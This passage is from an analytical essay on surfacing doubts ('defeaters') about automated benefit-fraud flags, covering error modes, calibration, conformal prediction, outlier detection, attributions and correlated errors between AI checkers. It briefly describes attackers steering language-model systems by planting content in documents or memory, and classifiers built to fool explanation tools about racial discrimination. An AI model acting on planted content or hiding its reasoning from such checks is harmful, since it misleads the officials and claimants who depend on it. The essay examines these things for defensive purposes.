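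The boundary between spurious correlation and general inaccuracy is blurred, though. Relying on grass to classify a cat video looks like a clear case of spurious correlation, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp classify it as inaccuracy, and an explanation can reveal it in a single case. The difference is presumably that the program also uses features that do distinguish cats from dogs. Its output therefore has some value when it doesn't rely on grass, which matters because a warning about an individual case is useful only if the output is sound in some cases.

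### Errors that the list leaves out

Lists of failures tend to have gaps even when experienced people draw them up. Shebl and colleagues tested this with two teams in English hospitals, who each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then looked at 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years and found that the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports. The sample is small, and staff do not report everything, but these professionals overlooked the possibility that a patient would not be given the drug, which gives designers reason to doubt that their own lists are complete.

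Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say their list of five modes may not be exhaustive. All five concern what a model has learned and from which data. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a wider FMEA for AI that also covers changes in data formats, unclear procedures for escalating a problem and weak control over updates. In one of their examples, no single component appears to have failed, but a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it.

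At least six further modes matter for decisions about people.

**Wrong or mismatched records.** HMRC, the British tax authority, matched Child Benefit claims against the Home Office's airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Its pilot included an early check of Pay As You Earn, the system employers use to report wages and deduct tax. According to a June 2026 National Audit Office press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC dropped this check when it began a first rollout in August 2025. By October it had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 eligible people lost payments in the rollout without warning. The National Audit Office attributes much of the problem to the missing check, which HMRC later restored. A current British wage is good evidence that somebody has not moved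 abroad, so HMRC had removed a rebutting defeater. The rollout also saved £60 million, which may help to explain why a faster process looked attractive.

Records can also contain signs that they are unreliable. The Home Office is using travel data to help decide which EU citizens have lost provisional residence rights by living elsewhere. Antena 3's *Marea Britanie începe să retragă drepturile de rezidență post-Brexit ale cetățenilor UE*, a Romanian report relaying the Guardian's coverage, describes a complaint by the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain. The group says that the data include flights people booked but never took, and that the Home Office questioned one applicant over a record with two outbound flights and no return between them. Either the applicant did not take one of those flights or the record is missing a return journey. Software could detect the contradiction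 and attach an undercutting warning. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's 2025 description of undercutting as contesting a system's data inputs fits this case, but their 2022 list has no entry for it.

A system can err because its target measures the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used American health-care algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. An uncertainty estimate would not have exposed this, because the algorithm could predict costs accurately. A count of the patient's chronic illnesses could have rebutted a low score.

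Software that applies fixed rules can be wrong without any statistical error if a rule misstates the law, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income to calculate debts. A claimant's payslips can sometimes contradict the result. But if a rule counts something as income that the law exempts, the output can be wrong even when every fact in the file is correct.

**Operator input errors.** Buijsman and Veluwenkamp attribute the misidentification aboard the Vincennes to an operator who forgot to reset a range, but their list does not cover such mistakes. Hospital staff make similar mistakes on paper; in two of the incidents that the FMEA teams had not foreseen, the prescription on the drug chart gave the wrong route of administration. The natural defeater is a warning that an entry is implausible or that a setting has not changed since the last case.

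**Deliberate gaming.** Buijsman and Veluwenkamp treat fraudsters who change their methods as an instance of covariate shift. Gaming deserves its own entry because people who game a system want their claims to look ordinary, so searching for unusual inputs is a poor way to find them. Pan and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which attackers could steer the later actions of a system built on language models by planting content in the documents or stored memory it consults. Defeaters can be gamed too. Once fraudsters learn that an entry in the population register clears a claimant, they will register. An office should therefore prefer evidence that is expensive to fake, such as several years of tax payments.

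**Fabricated content.** Language models sometimes invent facts and sources. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, apparently generated by an AI system. Such inventions are unusually easy to rebut because a program can look for each reference in a catalogue and each quotation in the judgment. The inaccurate information Air Canada's chatbot gave about bereavement fares is harder to rebut because somebody has to compare the meaning of its answer with that of the airline's fare rules.

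Incident reports can reveal failure modes that nobody foresaw. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) derives failure modes from public reports and compares its method to a post-mortem. The researchers could not examine the systems' components, and the reports by definition covered only failures that had already happened. An office that reviewed its own complaints and successful appeals in this way would at least have access to the system.

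### An FMEA for an invented risk score

The hypothetical FMEA below covers the benefits office system from the earlier examples. Severity measures the harm to an honest claimant who loses payments during an investigation. The detection rating is for an official who receives only the flag.

| Error mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number | Defeater | Detection with defeater | New priority number |
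|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | 6 | 9 | 8 | 432 | Register record at the stated address (rebutting) | 2 | 108 |
| Claim unlike the training cases | 6 | 6 | 9 | 324 | Warning of an unusual input (undercutting) | 4 | 144 |
| Rule counts a lodger's rent as income, though the law exempts it | 8 | 4 | 10 | 320 | None | 10 | 320 |
| Nationality tips the score | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 | Test of whether changing nationality removes the flag (undercutting) | 2 | 54 |
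| Model has no data on seasonal work | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | Payslips that the office asks the claimant to send (rebutting) | 5 | 150 |
| Income record belongs to a namesake | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | Different birth dates in the two files (undercutting) | 3 | 72 |

The register record brings the biggest improvement, because an official who looks for it will find a reason to doubt nine in ten of the wrong flags. She will also find a reason to doubt a fifth of the correct flags, and the priority number does not reflect these false alarms. A designer could therefore lower the detection ratings in every row by printing a warning beside every flag, even though this would not help officials tell wrong flags from correct ones.

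The record is also useful against errors outside its own row. If a claimant lives at the stated address, that counts in her favour whether the flag came from an inaccurate model or from a namesake's income. A designer could therefore choose this defeater without knowing why the system errs. Undercutting defeaters depend much more on an analysis of the system's errors, because a comparison of birth dates detects little besides mismatched records. Requests for missing facts also depend on that analysis, since a designer would have to notice that the model has no data on seasonal work before asking for payslips from it.

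The system has no useful defeater to show the official for the lodger rule. The claimant does receive the rent, her bank statement confirms it, and the official learned the same mistaken rule in training. A lawyer could find the error, but the office would then have to correct the rule, which would make a warning unnecessary. Once the other defeaters are in place, this row has the highest priority number in the table, so the office should next pay for a lawyer rather than more software.

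### Defeaters in safety assurance cases

Safety engineers use "defeater" in a related sense, to mean a doubt about a safety assurance case. Makers of drones, medical devices and other hazardous systems often write such a case, which is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the system is safe in a stated environment. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses the example of the claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. One defeater for this claim is "unless the battery monitor is not calibrated".

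Engineers raise such doubts about the system as a whole and respond with further evidence, a design change or limits on where the drone may fly. A defeater in Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's sense concerns one output and has to reach the person about to act on it. A doubt about calibration becomes such a defeater if the drone warns its pilot during a flight that nobody has calibrated the monitor.

Finding these doubts takes a lot of expert time, so Gohar and Lutz tested whether a language model could help. They instructed GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, without examples or background on the system. The claims came from two assurance cases for which human analysts had already written defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters, covered the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from its own beams. The other, with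 6 claims and 20 defeaters, covered the drone's battery.

Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the analysts' defeaters. The model matched more than half of them completely and over a third partially, and missed fewer than 15%. It also produced five plausible defeaters for the drone that the analysts had not recorded, including having to dodge repeated interference, such as attacks by birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about the budget. The researchers judged the matches themselves, and one of them had also written the battery defeaters used for comparison. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so the result is better evidence that the approach can work than of how well it would work now.

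The most relevant finding for public-sector systems is that the model tended to miss defeaters that cast doubt on an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider described what happens when a 10 MHz signal disappears. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, a defeater the model missed. A target that measures the wrong thing and a rule that misstates the law are similar errors, since both are in the assumptions of the people who commissioned the system.

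In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked how engineers should record a defeater once they have found one. They reviewed 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for good documentation, such as stating why a doubt was dismissed and what risk remains after a fix. They designed a card with sections headed what, why, who, when, where and how. One of their two worked examples is a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument had assumed that several sensors were safer than one. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can amplify each other's errors, and that the remedy is not available on every airframe.

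The second example, a circuit made of DNA, comes from a very different field. The team published twelve further cards for seven systems. So far they have shown only that they can fill in the cards themselves, and they leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists trivial doubts and omits serious ones so that its safety case looks robust.

A benefits office could use the same kind of review to extend its list of error modes. It would write down what officials take a flag to mean, for example "this claimant has probably left the country", and ask reviewers to complete the sentence with "unless". Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", which is useless here. "Unless the airline recorded a flight that she never took" is much better because it names an error mode and suggests what to look for.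 The "when" and "where" sections of the card would then help a designer attach the warning only to the cases it concerns.

Recording the reasons for a defeater also protects it from later cuts. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC did not formally assess the risks of its decisions between the pilot and the rollout. If a card for the wage check had recorded which claimants the check protected, whoever proposed removing it would have had a specific objection to answer.

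## Signals that the system is unreliable in this case

Once an office has listed the ways its system can err, it needs software that can detect when one of those errors is likely in a particular claim. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend uncertainty estimates, outlier detection, explanations of which features drove the output, and a log of past errors. Each can supply undercutting defeaters. Researchers have tested most of them, but far more often on images, hospital records and survey answers than on benefit claims.

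### Calibrated probabilities

Many systems compute a probability for each case and then reduce it to a flag. An official who saw the probability could judge how much to trust the flag, provided the model is calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration as a match between predicted and actual rates, so that events the model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

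In the invented benefits office, 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims are irregular. Suppose the model gives 300 of these claims a 40% chance of being irregular and the other 840 a chance of about 5%. The office flags claims even at 5% because only 2% of all claims are irregular. If 120 of the 300 and 40 of the 840 turn out to be irregular, the model is calibrated on flagged claims, and an official who sees "5%" beside a flag has good reason to doubt the flag.

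Calibration alone does not make a probability useful. A model that gave every flagged claim 14% would be calibrated too, but it would not help anybody decide which flags to doubt. A calibrated probability can also be badly wrong for a group the model does not distinguish. If 100 of the 300 claims at 40% came from seasonal workers, and only 10 of those were irregular compared with 110 of the other 200, then 40% would be correct for the 300 together but four times the actual rate for seasonal workers. Some methods calibrate a model within many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues point out that these methods often need more data than anyone has.

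Even a calibrated model makes confident errors. The 40 irregular claims at 5% are examples, and the official can't tell from the probability that they are irregular. Uncalibrated models make more of these errors. A neural network produces a raw number for each possible answer, and a function called softmax rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but softmax doesn't adjust them to match how often the network is right. Developers can correct them using past cases with known answers, for example by lowering 99% to 80% if the network was right in only 80% of the cases where it produced 99%. The correction works as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

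### Ensembles

Developers can also train many models on slightly different samples of the same data and check whether they agree. If half of them classify a claim as irregular, the answer depends on which sample the developers drew. *Self-consistency* is the chance that two models picked at random from this ensemble give the same answer. If ten models split seven to three, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so self-consistency is 53%, which is close to the minimum. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls roughly 20% of classifications in COMPAS data arbitrary by this measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses the measure in an ensemble that abstains whenever self-consistency falls below a level the user has set.

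Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in their study of RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the cut-off, so an ensemble is good at finding cases where the data don't determine the prediction.

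Unanimous models can still be wrong. Singh and Castillo tested a rule that predicts reoffending only if all 78 models predict it. The rule flagged 68.9% of those who returned to prison on a new sentence within five years, but also 27.8% of those who did not. Since 29% of the whole group returned, this implies that about half of the people it flagged did not. The models had learned from the same files and largely made the same errors. A unanimous prediction was still more informative than the base rate, but an official who doubted a score only when the models disagreed would not have doubted any of these predictions.

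The rule also resolves every disagreement in the prisoner's favour. Singh and Castillo defend this on the legal principle that defendants should have the benefit of the doubt. The rule missed 31% of those who returned to prison, while single models trained without the search for fairer alternatives missed 17% on average. However, the rule was more accurate overall, at 71% compared with 65%.

### Conformal prediction

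Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and the office chooses how often the set should contain the true one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out a widely used version, split conformal prediction. With an error rate of 10%, the invented office would proceed as follows:

1. It sets aside cases with known answers that the model did not learn from, here 999 flagged claims that investigators have settled.
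2. It gives each case a score that is higher the worse the model did. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new claim, it works out the score that each possible answer would have, and keeps every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

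If the 999 claims have the same proportions as the flagged claims above, the scores look like this:

| Number of claims | Model's chance of irregularity | True answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 701 | 5% | Regular | 0.05 |
| 158 | 40% | Regular | 0.40 |
| 105 | 40% | Irregular | 0.60 |
| 35 | 5% | Irregular | 0.95 |

The 900th smallest score is 0.60, so the set for a new claim includes every answer with a probability of at least 40%. A flagged claim at 5% gets the set "regular", which contradicts the flag. A claim at 40% gets both answers, which means that the model cannot exclude either of them at this error rate. The set does not show which answer is more likely, as Hullman and colleagues stress, and in this example the official would have learned more from the bare "40%". The advantage of conformal prediction is that it does not require a calibrated model, and a worse model mostly produces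 larger sets.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. It assumes that the new claim and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any place from first to thousandth, so the chance that it is among the 900 smallest is 90%. (Ties in the scores, as in the table, can only raise it.)

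This 90% is an average over claims and does not apply to the individual claim the official is reviewing. In the table, the sets miss the true answer for 35 of the 999 claims, well within the 10% allowed, but all 35 are irregular. The sets contain the true answer for every regular claim but for only 75% of the irregular ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, applied papers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalized", although no method can provide a guarantee for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes measuring how close a method comes to such a guarantee as essential.

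In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) measured how the reliability of predictions varied between groups. They predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a five-point question about the impact of AI, aiming for sets of possible answers that contained the true one 90% of the time. Their best model achieved 90.5% overall, but 86.7% for Black graduates and 92.3% for people of Asian or other backgrounds with some college education. Using a separate threshold for each group, the standard remedy, raised the figure for Black graduates to 92.5% but made the sets noticeably larger. It also widened the average gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points over 100 random data splits, because some thresholds were based on only 30 to 50 people. A small municipality would also have too few people in most of its minority groups to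 set reliable thresholds.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to let the system decide alone when the set has one answer and pass the case to a person when it has several. In the invented office, officials would review 300 of the 1,140 flagged claims, and the system would clear the other 840, of which 40 are irregular. Missing those 40 may be acceptable if it cuts the officials' work by about three quarters. But officials would then see none of the cases in which the set is wrong.

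Covariate shift can break the guarantee. Suppose the sets miss the truth for 2% of claimants with one employer and 20% of those with several. If people with several employers make up 8% of the calibration claims, the sets miss the truth in about 3.4% of cases. If that share later rises to half, they miss it in 11% of cases, but the sets look no different. Some versions of the method reweight the calibration cases to match a known change in the mix, and others adjust the threshold as errors are found. The second kind would be of little use to an office that seldom learns which claims were irregular.

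### Detecting unusual inputs

Covariate shift still affects recent models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pre-trained models for tabular data, the kind of data in most benefit files. All nine did worse on shifted data, with drops ranging from a negligible 0.003 to 0.060.

The obvious defence is to measure how unusual a case is. A nearest-neighbour detector computes the distance between a new claim and, say, the tenth most similar claim in the training data, based on differences in details such as age, income and rent. Developers first compute the same distance for ordinary claims that they held back from training. If the new claim's distance is greater than 95% of those distances, the software attaches a warning. It therefore also attaches a warning to about 5% of ordinary claims.

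Such detectors are good at recognising data from a very different source but poor at recognising a different kind of person. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested two dozen methods on records from two intensive-care databases, scoring them so that 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild familiar records and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. It scored 96.5 and 99.8 when the unfamiliar patients came from the other database. When it was trained only on patients over 70 and the unfamiliar patients were younger, it scored 50.0 and 56.8, and the other methods also performed almost at random. A benefits office is more likely to face the second problem, for example when a steelworks closes and its former workers apply on the same form as everyone else.

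The scores in that benchmark measure whether a method recognises unfamiliar patients, but a model may still handle an unfamiliar case well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 shifts in *When to Trust a PFN*. They classed seven as harmless because the model lost less than about 5 percentage points of accuracy. A nearest-neighbour detector raised an alarm practically every time on five of those seven. On two of the five, the model's accuracy had risen, by 9.4 points on census income data and by 2.3 points on hospital readmissions.

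Nguyen and colleagues propose an alternative that briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while still getting a set of known cases right. If the retraining can do both easily, the new cases probably differ from the familiar ones in a way that matters. This method raised no alarm on the census data, but it raised one almost every time on the hospital readmissions, and also on bank marketing data, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, a drop an office might well want to know about. They also show that no detector of this type can match its alarms perfectly to harm, because the harm depends on whether the new cases fall where the model makes mistakes.

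The method examines batches of 128 cases. A batch-level alarm can show a manager that this month's claims have changed, but it can't show an official which flag to doubt. The method also doesn't cover concept drift, such as when a new programme changes some jobseekers' prospects.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. One way to make the map is to blur parts of the image and record which blurs change the output. If blurring the lawn changes a classifier's label from "cat" to "dog" and blurring the animal changes nothing, the classifier relied on the lawn, and its label is poor evidence about the animal.

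The equivalent for a benefit claim is a list of the features that weighed most heavily. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would show this list only for flagged claims, to avoid overloading officials. They admit that it can be hard to interpret. It is obvious that grass has no bearing on whether an animal is a cat, but an official who reads that "age" weighed heavily may not be able to tell whether it should have, since its effect can depend on the rest of the claim. She also can't tell from the list when the model relied on sensible features and still got the answer wrong.

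Some attributions describe the model incorrectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the classifiers had learned. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) attacked two methods that probe a model with artificially altered cases. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on altered ones, and the attributions often failed to show race as the main factor. An office that buys a system from a vendor with something to hide should therefore not rely on attributions alone.

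A correct attribution may still depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Singh and Castillo's 78 models gave very different weights to the same features, yet made the same prediction for most prisoners. Two models might make the same prediction about a prisoner even if one attribution lists education first and the other omits it. An official who finds the first attribution odd has learned something about that model, but she has weaker grounds for doubting the prediction than she may think.

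### Logs of past errors

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also suggest logging the features behind decisions that turned out to be wrong. When the same combination appears in a new claim, the software would warn the official that the system has made mistakes with it before. They offer no test of the idea, but unlike the other methods, it does not require the office to know why the system errs. If flags on people with two part-time jobs are repeatedly overturned on appeal, the log can reveal the pattern whether the cause is a missing feature, a mismatched record or a change in the labour market.

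The main difficulty is the number of cases needed. In the invented office, 86% of flags are wrong anyway, so five flags in a row with the same combination of features would all be wrong 47% of the time by chance. The probability falls to about 5% only after 20 in a row, and an office that searched hundreds of combinations would still find several such runs by chance. The log also contains only errors that somebody discovered. It omits claimants who give up instead of appealing, and their cases may differ systematically from the rest.

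### Language models in casework

When an official uses a language model to summarise a file or answer a question about benefit rules, the simplest way to get a warning is to have the model state its confidence, but the stated figure can be far too high. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) required models to give a percentage confidence with each answer to a set of expert-level questions. GPT-4o got about 3% of them right, and its confidence was off by around 90 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem, because the organisers selected questions that leading models had failed, and newer models answer many more of them correctly.

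Software can instead ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) reports an average score of 0.79 for this approach, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. The method finds answers that the model makes up differently each time, but it misses errors that the model repeats consistently, such as an outdated benefit rule that appears throughout its training data.

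Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, alongside its paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong, so an official could not have assumed that an answer was right because the model had not declined. Results on general-knowledge questions are also a weak guide to how often a model would misread a claimant's file.

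### When the warning comes from the unreliable model

If a model gets a case wrong because its training included nothing like it, there is little reason to expect its confidence to be any better than its answer. This is largely a problem for methods that use only the model's own confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a program trained to distinguish cats from dogs that is shown a picture of an aeroplane. It has no option for "neither", and if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, its confidence will be high. They tested 14 image classifiers with a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, and on average over 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, found a similar problem in medical records, where almost no uncertainty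 technique convincingly identified unfamiliar patients.

The objection partly applies to ensembles too. An ensemble can show that the training data leave an answer open, but its members share those data and therefore share many blind spots. Li and colleagues add that with more training data the plausible models become more alike, so they disagree less, even about unfamiliar cases. In their experiment, detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as the training set grew.

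An outlier detector can work on the raw file, without the model, so that it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) recommends detectors that estimate how common a record is, because classifiers can be highly confident where they had no training data. Many detectors instead measure distances between the model's internal representations of cases, so they can miss differences the model never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. However, a detector that works without the model may flag an oddity in the file that has no effect on the output.

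Conformal prediction and error logs use what investigators found in earlier cases, which is evidence from outside the model. An office can use these findings to correct for a model that is overconfident in general or keeps failing on the same kind of claim, but not for errors on the first claims of a new kind, because nobody has investigated any yet.

All of these methods can also miss an error in the file. If the income record belongs to another person with the same name, the claim may look ordinary, and every model in an ensemble will use the same wrong income. The official would need information from outside the file to find the mistake.

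## Independent evidence that an output is wrong

An official who needs evidence from outside a claimant's file could look up a record at another agency, run a second model on different data, consult a specialist or ask the claimant. Any of these may give her a rebutting defeater.

All of these sources can fail in the same cases as the system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest checking whether an applicant is registered at the stated address and has paid taxes for several years, because the fraudsters they have in mind registered people at fake addresses. They add that this evidence and the model can become outdated together if the fraudsters change their methods. A medical specialist who examines a claimant may find something that no database contains, but her finding is weaker evidence if she read "possible fraud" beforehand. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article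 on AI in software security, that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

### Errors that coincide

A check is independent of a system if it errs no more often on the cases the system gets wrong than on the others. Suppose both answer yes or no, and each errs in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the check is right in 90% of the cases the system gets wrong, so it catches 90% of the system's errors.

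The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both err in exactly the same cases. When both have the error rate p, the chance that the check errs in a case the system got wrong is

p + r(1 − p)

With p = 10% and r = 0.5, the check misses 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55% of the system's errors and catches only 45%.

Because the system and the check are equally accurate, each is the wrong one in half of their disagreements, however correlated their errors are. Correlation does make their agreement less reassuring. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 1.2% if their errors are independent and 6% if the correlation is 0.5.

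In the invented benefits office, the system wrongly flags 10% of regular claims, and 10% of regular claimants have no record in the population register at their stated address. If these errors are independent, 882 of the 980 wrongly flagged claimants have a record that supports their claim. But the errors may be correlated, since somebody who moved last month may have both an unusual-looking file and an outdated register entry. With a correlation of 0.5, only 441 of the 980 would have such a record.

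The other 539 would be worse off than before the search. An official who finds no record and assumes that the register's errors are independent of the system's will put the chance of irregularity at 57%. If that assumption still holds for irregular claims, the true figure is 19%, because the 539 honest claimants without a record far outnumber the 128 irregular ones. Most of the people affected by the overestimate would have just moved house.

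### Second models

In Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's cat video example, poor lighting could mislead the image classifier but not the barking detector, so there is some reason to expect their errors to differ. A second image classifier would also be less reliable on the dark video.

An office that uses a language model to read case files could have another company's model check its work, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both models might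 therefore make the check more accurate but less independent.

Something similar happens with legal questions, which are closer to an official's work. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so another model had the right answer for about five in six of the best model's errors. An official who saw every disagreement would have been warned about most of those errors, but also about many correct answers.

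Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent models. By the same formula, no number of models with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall in accuracy.

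Other measurements are in the same range. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) puts 32 models at about two effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the lowest correlation among these studies, 0.21, with ten open-weight models worth 3.5 independent ones. If two models each erred in 10% of cases, one would catch 71% of the other's errors at a correlation of 0.21 and 55% at 0.39. These percentages are only a rough guide for a benefits office, since the researchers measured the correlations on other tasks.

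Language models' errors may be more strongly correlated when they make predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These figures measure the size and direction of errors, so they can't be used in the formula for right and wrong answers. But a fraud score is also a forecast of what an investigator would find, so the result is a reason for caution about using one language model's prediction to confirm another's.

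Shared errors also matter to someone who looks for a second chance elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If some applicants really are unsuitable, we would expect every firm to reject some of them, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference.

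Comparing outputs from several systems can reduce errors even when the systems don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet a majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Benefit rules also have such parts, where a vote between models is least likely to help.

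### Choosing and measuring a second source

A different supplier is a reasonable first place to look for a second model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to judge product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The lower correlation is useful, but errors across families are still far from independent.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together than comparing their suppliers' names. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink each pair's answers together, since texts with common patterns compress better. They corrected for the mix of characters in the answers, then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. On a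 measure of shared errors that corrects for chance, the least similar fifth of pairs scored 0.086 and the most similar fifth scored 0.167. Grouping pairs by similarity of meaning instead showed almost no difference. The method could help an office choose candidate models, but the association was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

An office therefore has to measure the errors themselves. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a system and a check together, so a check can be independent of one system but not another. The chance that both are wrong on a case is the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are difficult for both. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this chance is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%.

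To estimate this, Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio. Testers collect cases with known errors, some made by the system and some from elsewhere. They then divide the check's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on the others. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In an adapted version for the invented office, 55% of wrongly flagged claimants have no register record in the correlated example, compared with 10% of regular claimants in general, so the ratio is 5.5.

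Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of error and measuring again whenever either model changes. The article contains no new measurements, but a benefits office could apply the idea to its flags with fairly little work. A random sample of 100 flagged claims would include about 86 wrong flags, enough to tell whether the register clears nearly all of those claimants or only about half. Measuring independence on missed irregular claims would be much harder because only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims are irregular, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none.

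Ghanem prefers checks that do not involve a trained model, when such checks exist. A rule that compares the birth dates in two files, for example, won't share a language model's misreadings.

### Why not put the evidence in the model?

A designer might object that any fact reliable enough to overturn an output should be one of the model's inputs. The software would then weigh that fact the same way every time, and officials would have fewer wrong flags to correct.

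This objection succeeds for the population register. If the register's errors are independent of the system's, cancelling every flag on a claimant with a record would leave 226 of the 1,140 flags, of which 128 would be right. The office would miss another 32 irregular claims. But a flagged claim with a record has a 3.5% chance of being irregular, so if investigation is worthwhile only above a 10% chance, an official who read all 914 records would not have investigated those claims either. Asking her to read them would waste her time. The barking detector is open to the same objection, because an engineer who has the soundtrack could train one program on pictures and sound together.

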